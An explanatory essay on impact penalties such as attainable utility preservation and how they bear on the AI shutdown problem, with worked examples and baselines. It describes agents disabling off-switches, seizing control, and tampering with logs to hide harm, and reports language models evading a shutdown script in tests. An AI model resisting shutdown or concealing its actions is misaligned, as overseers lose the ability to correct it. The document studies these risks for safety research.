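# The Shutdown Problem for Agents with Impact-Penalised Objectives

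## Impact penalties, shutdown and the question of reactivation

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward. It grows with the distance between the agent's situation and a baseline, often the situation that would have arisen had the agent done nothing. It is meant to stop the agent from disturbing things that its designers forgot to mention. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. Impact penalties affect this problem because shutdown is a large change, at least in what the agent can achieve, and so is avoiding a shutdown that was about to happen. How an agent with an impact penalty values its own shutdown therefore depends on the details of the penalty. It also depends on whether anyone will switch the agent on again, a possibility that the best-known formal models leave out.

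### The agent and its rewards

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). At each time step, the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

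The value of a state, V(s), is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any way of acting can collect from there. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 if γ is 0.9, and 250 if γ is 0.996, the default in the experiments in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The paper represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent never leaves. The agent receives no task reward there, so the state's value is zero.

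Most impact penalties define their baseline using the no-op, written ∅, which is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. This is harmless for a single step. Over a longer stretch, being idle and being off differ, because an idle agent still observes the world and can start acting again whenever that looks worthwhile, while an agent that is off can do neither.

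### The general form of an impact penalty

Designers can usually say what they want done. It is much harder to list everything that should stay as it is. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment, and point out that designers are more likely to get the environment part wrong. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a charge for large changes can serve as a rough substitute for the missing part. In the form that Krakovna and her co-authors use, the agent receives at each step

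r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where b is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty against the task.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching a cup and loses 1 for every step it takes. The direct route takes four steps and knocks over a vase, while the detour takes six steps and avoids it. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1 and β is 5. The direct route's score falls to 1, and the robot takes the detour. (This calculation ignores the moved cup, which a real penalty might also count.) Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making the omelette whatever it was worth, whereas a large task reward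 can outweigh a penalty.

The designer of an impact penalty must choose a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. The baseline might be the agent's starting state or the state that inaction would have produced. The deviation measure might count the states the agent can no longer reach or, as in attainable utility preservation (AUP), track the most the agent could achieve for each of several auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues also treat the penalty's weight as a design choice, because in an environment that reacts strongly to small actions, a heavy penalty makes the agent do nothing and a light one allows side effects.

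*Conservative Agency* gives a reason for limiting an agent's impact that also applies directly to shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a game played in rounds. Designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice a mistake and supply a better one. If an agent in a factory wrecks expensive machines in the first round, the correction comes too late. The correction also fails if the agent has hidden where nobody can correct it.

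### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, and they study a miniature case with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which and acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a goal for normal operation, which they do not fully trust, and a second goal that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) that meets five conditions:

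1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues the normal goal.

The agent is banned from causing the button press because of a problem with the obvious fix for shutdown avoidance, which is to reward the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the agent will still give up some utility to keep the button unpressed. If it is too large, the agent will give up some utility to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it might deliberately cause harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it. In 2015 the authors knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

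They were also sceptical of penalties as a remedy. They argued that a penalty for blocking the button leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent will search for ways to block the button that the definition doesn't cover. Part of this objection doesn't apply to an impact penalty, which contains no list of forbidden acts. But an agent that maximises reward minus penalty still searches for plans that score well on both, and some of those plans may exploit the way the penalty measures impact.

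Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, reduced the conditions to three, requiring that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. His framework resembles a Markov decision process without the reward function, since rewards belong to training and his theorems concern whatever preferences the trained agent ends up with. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Under a few mild-looking assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to cause it. The only exception is an agent with no preference between the two outcomes.

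Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, loosens Thornley's conditions in three ways. His agent has to comply only in specified circumstances, because the right response to shutdown may differ between situations. He replaces the button with a request. He also drops the ban on causing the request, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Those catastrophic cases are the relevant circumstances for the argument about existential risk, which is his subject.

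Part of the case for AUP is that it penalises the agent for shutting itself down as well as for escaping shutdown. Thorstad's version drops the ban on self-shutdown, so penalising it is no longer needed to meet any requirement.

### Why a reward maximiser resists

An agent does not need a built-in survival instinct to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its authors, as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and explains that a rational agent resists because it cannot achieve its objective, whatever that is, once it is off.

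Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it runs and discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step. It assigns probability q to its operators trying to switch it off permanently at the end of the current step, and they will make no later attempt. The agent can work as usual, or it can spend the step disabling the switch and receive no reward for that step. Working is worth 1 + (1 − q) · γ/(1 − γ), and disabling the switch is worth γ/(1 − γ), so disabling is worth more whenever q exceeds (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is about 11 per cent when γ is 0.9 and 0.4 per cent when γ is 0.996, so a patient agent would give up a step's work to remove even a remote chance of shutdown. Thornley proves a general result of this kind, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

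Conversely, an agent has a reason to seek shutdown if it expects its future rewards to add up to less than zero, because the terminal state is then the best it can reach.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this describes real systems. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that even if survival is useful for one goal, this does not settle what the whole set favours. He also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A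 team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Confusion about instructions probably explains much of the original result. This does not affect the argument about reward maximisers, because that argument concerns what follows from an objective, and an impact penalty changes the objective.

### Four kinds of stopping

All the models described so far treat shutdown as final. Thornley makes the pressed button a terminal node, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign shutdown a fixed payoff of zero. In practice, operators often stop a machine to repair it and start it again. Even *Conservative Agency* contains this tension, since it includes both rounds of correction and a terminal off-state. "Shutdown" and similar terms refer to at least four different events, and an agent has reason to value each differently.

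In a permanent shutdown the agent stops acting and observing and never resumes. Everything it could still have achieved is lost to it.

An off spell is a period when the agent is off, followed by reactivation. If the agent comes back with the same objective, it loses some time and whatever opportunities pass while it is off, but it keeps its later prospects. The clearest example of shutdown in Soares and colleagues is a program that saves itself to disk and then cuts the power, and it would be physically possible for someone to restart that program the next morning.

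An agent may also be restarted with a changed objective. Judged by the old objective, this can be as bad as permanent shutdown, or worse if the new objective conflicts with the old one. An agent that maximises a utility function U evaluates a switch to another function by its effect on U, which is usually bad. The agent may therefore have good reason to accept a temporary shutdown that leaves its objective unchanged and to resist one that changes it, even if both last equally long.

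Finally, interruption leaves the agent running while its operators temporarily override its actions, as when a warehouse worker takes the controls of a robot and steers it away from a shelf. The agent keeps observing, and perhaps learning, during the override.

### Where the question of reactivation comes from

When Alexander Turner first proposed AUP in 2018, he asked how an agent might reason about a shutdown that ends in reactivation, but he gave no answer. His formalism covers only permanent shutdown, after which the agent receives no further observations and its attainable utility is zero for every goal. He included the question in a list of the method's flaws, under the heading of embedded agency, where he also remarked that AUP relies heavily on counterfactuals.

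In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent embedded when it is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than the world and built from the same kind of parts, so the world can alter or copy it. Standard models instead place the agent outside the world, like someone playing a video game who affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen.

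An off switch is hard to fit into the standard picture because it acts on the agent itself, and counterfactuals are hard to fit for a related reason. A Markov decision process specifies what would follow from each action, including actions the agent never takes. But an embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, and if the agent can predict that choice with certainty, the alternatives have probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the usual formula for the expected result of an alternative then divides zero by zero.

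An impact penalty compares what the agent does with what would have happened had it done nothing. If doing nothing would let the operators switch the agent off on Monday and on again on Thursday, the comparison requires a value for the agent's prospects on Thursday. That value depends on what the agent will then remember and which objective it will then have, but the 2018 formalism sets the value to zero.

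## How attainable utility preservation values being switched off

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) defines impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Being switched off is a large change by this definition, but the penalty applies not to being off but to actions that change whether the agent will be off, compared with what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

### Goals as scores for histories

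The 2018 agent scores histories of its actions and observations, whereas the Markov decision process attaches rewards to states of the world. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any sequence of actions and observations, and one such function, uₐ, is the agent's task. In the full version, the auxiliary goals are all computable utility functions, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Turner's worked examples use three or four.

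Every utility function must assign 0 to an empty tape. The tape is what the environment sends back to the agent, and it stays blank once someone deactivates the agent, so what happens in the world after that does not affect the score. A goal of making paperclips and a goal of preventing them therefore both assign 0 to a future in which the agent is off, even though switching it off might serve the second goal perfectly well.

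The attainable utility of a goal after action aₜ is the best expected score over the next m steps:

Qᵤ(aₜ) = Σ(oₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(oₜ₊₁) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘ) u(aₜoₜ … aₜ₊ₘoₜ₊ₘ) · P

Here P is the probability, according to the agent's own model, of those observations given those actions. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and each maximum picks the best action in response.

The score covers only the window from t to t + m, so past achievements don't count. Turner compares attainable utility to the additional money a person could earn within a year by acting optimally, rather than the money that person already has. One reader objected that such a score can't express the goal of doing something exactly once, because an agent that has already done it would still count as able to do it. Turner replied that he wanted to measure future ability. Someone who does many jumping jacks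 and then cripples himself has lost the ability, however many he did before. Similarly, an agent that finishes its work and is then switched off has an attainable utility of zero for that work.

The maxima in attainable utility also complicate the treatment of shutdown, because they cover everything the agent could do later, including resisting. If people plan to switch the agent off tomorrow and it could stop them this afternoon, its attainable utility this morning is high for almost every goal. The planned shutdown lowers that figure only if the agent calculates what it could achieve after letting the afternoon pass without stopping them.

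### The two penalties

For this reason the penalty uses inaction rollouts. For each action in a plan, the agent imagines stopping just before that action and doing nothing until the plan ends. It then imagines taking the action and doing nothing after that. The penalty is the weighted difference between what it could attain at the end of each:

Penalty(a) = Σ w(u) · | E[Qᵤ after inaction] − E[Qᵤ after the action] |

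The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, w(u) is the weight of goal u, and E is the average over the observations the agent expects. In Turner's example, the agent plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for walking depends on the difference between the agent's abilities in two cases. In the first, it opens the door and then stands still for two steps. In the second, it opens the door, walks across and stands still for one step. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it penalises a gain in ability as much as an equal loss.

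Turner calls this the long-term penalty. He also defines an immediate penalty, which measures attainable utility from the step right after the action, and he penalises the agent by whichever is larger. The immediate penalty captures effects that fade before the rollout ends, such as temporary self-improvement.

Every term in the penalty is an absolute value, so no later action can reduce the total. Turner proves this as Lemma 2. An agent that disables its off-switch therefore cannot cancel the resulting penalty by repairing the switch. Once the switch is broken, doing nothing leaves the agent running, so the repair is a second departure from the default and adds to the penalty.

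### The impact unit, the budget and the epoch

These penalties need a scale. Turner imagines a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit. The agent estimates it afresh at every step and uses the smallest non-zero value it has ever calculated. The budget N is the number of such impacts the designers allow, and the agent maximises

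uₐ(history) − Σ Penalty(aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

Task utility never exceeds 1, and doing nothing scores at least 0 with no penalty, so the agent will never choose an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Turner uses this to prohibit certain actions by giving them a penalty of 1.01. One prohibition covers any action the agent expects to increase the impact unit, since a larger unit would lower the scaled penalty of everything else. A reader pointed out that this might eliminate about half of all actions, and Turner agreed that this was a good point. The other prohibition applies when the unit is zero, because the penalty cannot be divided by it. Every action except doing nothing then gets a penalty of 1.01, and the agent freezes. If it also signals that it has frozen, people can take it offline.

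The agent plans to the end of the epoch (Turner suggests a length such as 100 years), takes the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. It counts the penalties already incurred in the epoch against any plan that involves acting, but not against a plan of pure inaction, so doing nothing becomes increasingly attractive as the budget runs out.

No theory determines how large N should be. Turner proposes starting with a small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful, but he concedes that greedy operators might abuse this scheme. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he had become less excited about getting good results from low-impact agents because he expected bad competitive dynamics around a setting for how much impact an agent may have.

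His first theorem, "no free attainable utility", states that an action which changes how well the agent can pursue its task also changes how well it could pursue some other goal. A commenter on the Alignment Forum found the proof unclear and supplied a simpler one. It uses the utility function that gives 1 to every history beginning with the chosen action and 0 to every history beginning with a no-op. This proves the theorem for an uninteresting reason, because the function depends only on the agent's choice and not on anything about the world.

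The theorem also needs the full set of computable goals. Another reader imagined an agent whose auxiliary goals concern only intact vases and flowerpots, in a place where all of them are already broken. Every attainable utility stays at zero, so the agent incurs no penalty for anything it does, including escaping shutdown. The zero-unit rule would catch this extreme case, since the paperclip would have no measurable impact either. Outside such cases, shutdown has a measurable impact even with a poorly chosen set of goals, because the empty tape reduces the attainable utility of any goal the agent could still attain to zero.

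### Three squares and a switch

The main shutdown example in Turner's post has three squares in a row, with an agent on the left square and a human nearby, who take turns acting. The agent can do nothing, move left or right, disable its off-switch, or shut itself down. The human can do nothing or, unless the agent has disabled the switch, turn the agent off. The task is to be in the left square, and the auxiliary goals are to be in the left, centre and right squares, each weighted one third. Turner sets N at 1 and the impact unit at 0.5, and calculates attainable utility over three steps, which is enough to reach any square.

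Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the human will press the switch. If it does nothing, then in those 95 per cent of cases it ends up off, with an attainable utility of 0 for all three goals. If it disables the switch, it stays on and can attain 1 for each. In the other 5 per cent of cases it stays on either way. The penalty for disabling the switch is

⅓ · 0.95 · (|0 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |0 − 1|) = 0.95, or 19/20

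and dividing by 1 × 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. That is above 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

If the agent shuts itself down, this makes no difference in the 95 per cent of cases where it would have shut down anyway. In the remaining 5 per cent, it loses an attainable utility of 1 for each goal. The penalty is therefore 0.05, or 0.1 after scaling.

The same formula gives the scaled cost for other forecasts:

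| Chance that the human presses the switch | Disabling the switch | Self-shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Staying on and going off are both penalised because each moves the agent away from what it expects to happen. Whichever the agent expects less gets the larger penalty. In this small world an agent that is on can attain every goal, so the penalty is the change in the probability of being on. Turner considers making that change the entire penalty by using a single auxiliary goal that is worth 1 for as long as the agent has not been deactivated.

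The agent still prefers to stay on because it does better at its task that way, so it lacks the indifference to the switch that Thornley's theorems would require. The penalty discourages the agent from acting on that preference, but the size of the penalty depends on the agent's forecast, so it changes if, for instance, the human unexpectedly reaches for the switch.

### When shutdown is certain

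In a variant that Turner calls "Temptation", the task is to reach the right square, and the agent is certain that the human will switch it off. It can succeed only by disabling the switch. Turner gives the scaled penalty as 1.9 and concludes that the agent will let itself be switched off, but that figure still assumes a 95 per cent probability of shutdown. If shutdown is certain, the raw penalty is 1 and the scaled penalty is 2, which leads to the same conclusion.

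The impact unit of 0.5 is harder to reconcile with certain shutdown. The human moves straight after the agent, so if shutdown is certain, the agent can attain nothing afterwards whether it makes a paperclip or does nothing. The penalty for making a paperclip, and therefore the impact unit, is then zero. Under the zero-unit rule, every action except the no-op gets a penalty of 1.01. The agent still leaves the switch alone, but it would also refuse to take a harmless step to the right.

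Even with a 95 per cent chance of shutdown, the stipulated unit is too large. Making a paperclip could matter only in the 5 per cent of cases when the agent stays on, so the unit could be at most 0.05, unless making the paperclip changed the chance of shutdown. Disabling the switch would then have a scaled penalty of at least 19, and self-shutdown a penalty of at least 1 instead of 0.1. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but the relative sizes of the penalties are more informative than their absolute sizes.

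A false alarm would also have lasting effects, because the agent keeps the smallest non-zero unit it has ever calculated. If an agent in this world once calculated that its shutdown was 99.9 per cent likely, and then stayed on, it would use a unit of 0.001 or less from then on. The penalties for its later actions would be hundreds of times larger than with a unit of 0.5.

Under Turner's Lemma 3, an agent does nothing if it believes that it will be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does. Every long-term penalty is then zero, including the paperclip penalty that serves as the impact unit, so the zero-unit rule applies. Turner calls the impact unit a canary for the long-term penalty. That penalty would not deter an agent that expects to be off when the rollout ends, so it is safer for the agent to do nothing. "Temptation" doesn't strictly meet the lemma's premise, since disabling the switch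 would keep the agent on, but the rule still applies because it depends only on the paperclip penalty.

The lemma applies only when shutdown is completely certain. If the chance of shutdown is 99.99 per cent, any action that leaves that chance unchanged incurs a long-term penalty of at most 0.0001, so only the immediate penalty still restrains it. But an agent that is certain its operators will retire it within a 100-year epoch is useless from the first day. Turner also told a reader that he assumes the no-op keeps the agent online in a low-power state. By Lemma 3, a machine that would run down unless it fetched its own fuel would do nothing.

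### When the agent stops resisting

According to Lemma 4, if an agent without the penalty prefers doing nothing both to avoiding shutdown and to shutting itself down, then the agent with the penalty does too. This is because inaction has a penalty of zero and the alternatives have penalties of zero or more, so subtracting the penalties can't make the alternatives more attractive.

This reasoning is sound if "doing nothing" means doing nothing for the rest of the plan. It can fail if the agent prefers to do nothing now because it can do valuable work later. For example, waiting one step and then doing the work might score 1, while avoiding shutdown and then resting scores 0.9. If the work carries a penalty of 0.5 and avoiding shutdown carries one of 0.1, the penalised scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent now prefers to avoid shutdown. Lemma 4 must therefore also assume that penalties on the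 agent's later actions don't change which option it prefers.

Theorem 3 covers the harder case of an agent whose best action for its task is to avoid shutdown. Let U be the additional score, after penalties, that the agent expects to achieve if nobody disables it. The agent stops avoiding shutdown whenever

U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N · ImpactUnit)

Since no score can exceed 1, a scaled penalty above 1 is enough to deter the agent from disabling its off switch, whatever its task. The theorem assumes that the impact unit is not zero. It also assumes that the agent correctly predicts its shutdown, because the penalty depends on that prediction. If the agent doesn't expect anyone to press the switch, it incurs little penalty for disabling it.

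The condition is stricter than necessary. In the three-square world, if the human presses the switch with probability p, disabling it raises the agent's expected task score by p, because a press would lose the agent a score of 1. The scaled penalty for disabling it is 2p, which is twice the benefit however likely the press is, even when 2p is below 1 and the theorem does not apply.

The budget matters more than the probability in this example. With N at 2, the scaled penalty falls to p and the agent is indifferent between disabling the switch and doing nothing. With N at 3 and a 95 per cent chance of a press, disabling the switch scores about 0.37 and doing nothing scores 0.05, so the agent disables it. Turner expects the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown to be far above 1 in practice, as long as the designers choose conservative values for N and the impact unit. That is plausible for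 a unit as small as the impact of one paperclip. But operators who keep raising N to get more work from the agent also reduce the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown.

Turner notes that Theorem 3 applies to anything that might disable the agent, not only to designated off-switches. He counts this as an advantage, since it weakens self-protection in general. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* objected that a shutdown button might carry a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or might be an obstacle, which the agent should remove. The penalty depends only on what the agent can attain, so it discourages removing either one equally. A robot with this penalty would have as much reason to let floodwater reach its batteries as to let its owner switch it off. The agent would need to know where the obstacle came from to tell the two apart, and the formalism doesn't include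 that information.

Turner has since added a warning to his post that it treats reward functions as specifications of what an agent wants. He now regards this as a misconception, because reward in training shapes a system's internal workings and need not become its goal. The lemmas and the theorem describe an agent that maximises the penalised score. The 2018 results don't address whether training on that score would produce such an agent.

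### Seizing control or going into a box

One reader raised the case of a more capable agent that realises it could almost certainly take control from people whenever it liked, and knows that they are about to put it in a box, where it could achieve very little. The reader thought the agent would be penalised more for going into the box, because that changes its abilities so drastically. Turner answered that it would be penalised more for seizing control. The agent goes into the box by default, so letting that happen is no departure from inaction.

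The reader then argued that the penalty for seizing control might also be very small. An agent that does nothing for one step can still seize control at the next, so its attainable utility is high whether it acts now or waits, and the immediate penalty could be close to zero. Turner had said that the long-term penalty would be large, because by the end of the rollout the agent would be in the box if it had done nothing, but deactivated if people had caught it resisting. The reader objected that a boxed agent can achieve almost as little as a deactivated one, so this penalty might be tiny too.

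Turner answered that gaining control one step earlier is significant when the unit of comparison is a single paperclip, and that even an attainable utility of 0.1 inside the box would produce a relatively huge penalty. He also argued that if the first step of the plan incurred almost no penalty, the step that finally succeeded would incur a large one.

The last answer is the strongest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the agent's average attainable value across the auxiliary goals is 0.05 in the box, 0 if it is deactivated, and 0.9 once it is in control. Its plan has two steps, and people will deactivate it if it stops after the first. The first step lowers the rollout's value from 0.05 to 0, for a penalty of 0.05. The second raises it from 0 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.9. If the agent could do everything in one step, the penalty would be 0.85. With N at 1 and an impact unit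 of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9 for two steps and 1.7 for one, and either is high enough to deter the agent.

An agent can't escape the long-term penalty for seizing control by splitting the seizure into small steps. The penalty is defined so that the rollout after each step is the baseline for the next, so the penalties along a plan add up to at least the gap between the agent's attainable utility under inaction and its attainable utility when the plan ends. But this argument requires the gap to remain at the end of the plan. If the agent seizes control and then shuts itself down on a timer, the gap is gone by then.

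### Approval incentives

If an agent is penalised for changing its chance of being shut down, it has a reason to care how people will react to what it does. Turner calls this an approval incentive. He suggests that people commit in advance to leaving the agent on until the epoch ends, until it signals that the zero-unit rule has frozen it, or until they see it behave badly. An action they would dislike then raises the chance that they switch it off, and the agent is penalised for that increase. The agent has to predict what would make people switch it off, but it doesn't have to learn what they value.

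People's commitment to leave a well-behaved agent alone is important because the penalty applies to decreases in the chance of shutdown as well as increases. Suppose they have made no such commitment, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they will switch the agent off for reasons of their own. A helpful act that reassures them and reduces this chance to 1 per cent would also be penalised. With the commitment, the chance starts near zero and can only go up, so in practice the penalty applies only to acts that people disapprove of.

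The size of the penalty again depends on the scale. If N times the impact unit is 0.001, and the agent could otherwise attain every goal in full, an action that raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point has a scaled penalty of 10. The agent would reject that action for any task. Even a tenth of a percentage point would use up the entire budget.

Such sensitivity could easily paralyse the agent. Almost anything it does will shift the chance of shutdown slightly, if only because its model is uncertain. Turner calculates the impact unit from the immediate penalty, which excludes this noise, so the noise counts in full against every other action. One reader worried that making a paperclip might be the only thing the agent could do without alarming anyone. Turner thought the noise would average out closer to zero for actions that people approve of, but admitted that he kept changing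 his mind about whether the effect was desirable. He later reported, tentatively, that a reformulated long-term penalty would remove the effect.

The incentive can also work against the people it is meant to protect, because an agent with this penalty might be willing to save strangers but not its own supervisors. Suppose an earthquake on the San Andreas fault is about to strike the engineers who supervise the agent. If the agent does nothing, there may be nobody left who can switch it off. Warning them would preserve their control. This would change the agent's attainable utility for many goals, so the agent would be penalised for it. Turner agreed with the reader who raised this, but said he had been thinking of remote, local disasters that wouldn't affect the agent's survival.

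In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner explained the incentive in terms of power. Because the agent hasn't gained power over people, they can switch it off if they dislike what it is starting to do. It therefore tends to choose behaviour that won't make it lose much power.

None of this gives the agent a reason to avoid harm that people won't notice. Turner acknowledged in 2018 that the agent would do small, bad things only if it was "practically sure we won't find out". The step-by-step penalty even favours hiding the evidence first. Suppose a harmful act would have a 10 per cent chance of coming to light and getting the agent switched off, and the agent could otherwise attain every goal in full. If the agent acts openly, the risk of shutdown alone adds a raw penalty of 0.1. But the agent could first tamper with a log that would have recorded the act. The tampering incurs almost no penalty,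 because if the agent then did nothing, there would be no harm to discover and nobody would switch it off. Once the log is unreliable, the harmful act no longer changes the chance of shutdown, so it avoids the 0.1 penalty. Turner lists concealment among the known ways of gaming the penalty and hopes that a test of whether each action serves the task will rule it out.

The reader who raised the earthquake noted that the incentive depends on the approval people actually give, which may differ from what they would give if they knew everything. An agent could even cause a natural disaster without anyone realising, unless people had good tools for inspecting its reasoning. Turner replied that he wasn't assuming an agent so opaque that it had almost no chance of getting caught, and he had a rough intuition that the incentive would outweigh even fairly good odds of escaping detection. The reader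 answered that most machine-learning systems were extremely opaque to the tools available at the time, and that a safety argument shouldn't depend on better ones.

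## Which counterfactual the agent compares itself with

Turner's penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Other designers have used different baselines: the situation in which the agent started, the situation that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since then, or a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. The choice of baseline can determine whether the penalty discourages or encourages resistance when people are about to shut the agent down.

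### One robot, one technician, four baselines

Suppose a warehouse switches on a sorting robot at nine in the morning. At five in the afternoon a technician walks over to switch it off permanently, and she will succeed unless the robot disables its switch. Let the robot's attainable utility, averaged over its auxiliary goals, be 1 while it is on and 0 once it is off. The penalty is the absolute difference between that figure just after five and the same figure in the baseline. (This leaves out the parcels and the damage to the switch.)

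Under the starting-state baseline, the robot compares itself with how it was at nine, when it was on. If the technician succeeds, the robot has lost everything it could do at nine, and the penalty is 1. If the robot disables the switch, the penalty is 0. The penalty therefore gives it an extra reason to resist shutdown.

If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the robot on, the robot's attainable utility there is 0. Being off matches the baseline, and staying on deviates from it.

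The inaction baseline is the situation that would have arisen if the robot had done nothing since nine. Under this baseline, the penalty depends on why the technician has come. If the warehouse switches everything off at five, she would have switched off an idle robot too, so complying carries no penalty and disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1. But suppose she has come because the robot has been crushing parcels. An idle robot would have crushed nothing and would still be on, so complying now carries a penalty of 1 and disabling the switch carries none. The penalty therefore favours resistance when the robot's behaviour has made correction necessary.

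The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the situation at five, with the technician already on her way. If the robot does nothing, she will switch it off, whatever her reason for coming, so complying incurs no penalty and disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1. The robot was already penalised for crushing the parcels, and that penalty included any increase in the chance of shutdown that it foresaw at the time.

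| Baseline | Routine visit: comply | Routine visit: disable switch | Visit provoked by the robot: comply | Visit provoked by the robot: disable switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never switched on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These figures are for a penalty that counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent would incur no penalty for disabling the switch under any of the baselines.

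### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015) introduced the idea of comparing the world with an agent to the world without it. Their agent maximises u − μR, where u is its score for the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success at the task can't make up for an arbitrarily large impact.

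R compares the likely future of the world if the agent turned on with the likely future if the agent stayed off. Both possibilities must have some chance of happening, so Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. X can be almost certain, because a probability conditional on an event doesn't depend on how likely that event was.

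The two worlds will always differ in the positions of their atoms, so the comparison uses a list of millions or billions of larger facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one possible set of values for the whole list, one version of the measure is

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |

Even if the agent did nothing of note, X could show up in this comparison, since a running computer uses electricity and people who know it is running may behave differently. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore leave the agent's own electricity consumption off the list, though a whole county's consumption can stay on it if the agent's share is too small to detect. They also put the agent in a sealed box to stop people from seeing whether it is active, not to confine it. If the agent has to send messages, they suggest that the box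 also contain something else, such as a chatbot, that would send one if the agent never came on. A coherent message is then no longer a sign that X happened.

These precautions fail with the warehouse technician because she knows that the robot is on. She wouldn't have walked over to a machine that had never started, so her walk counts towards the robot's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that once it is clear that an AI has done something, the news alone might influence economic policy or the development of AI, and that there may be no value of μ that produces anything between an agent that does nothing and one that has a large impact. This baseline also gives the robot a reason to avoid attracting attention, including from people who might want to switch it off.

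Shutdown has little impact by this standard, because a robot that is off resembles one that was never switched on. Once the robot has collected its reward, it may even have a reason to switch itself off.

### Interference and offsetting

The starting-state baseline gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they demonstrate it in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by a route that takes the sushi off the belt or by an equally long route that leaves it alone.

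Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, it took the sushi away from the customer whether the penalty measured attainable utility or relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state. With either inaction baseline, the agent let the customer eat, since he would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing.

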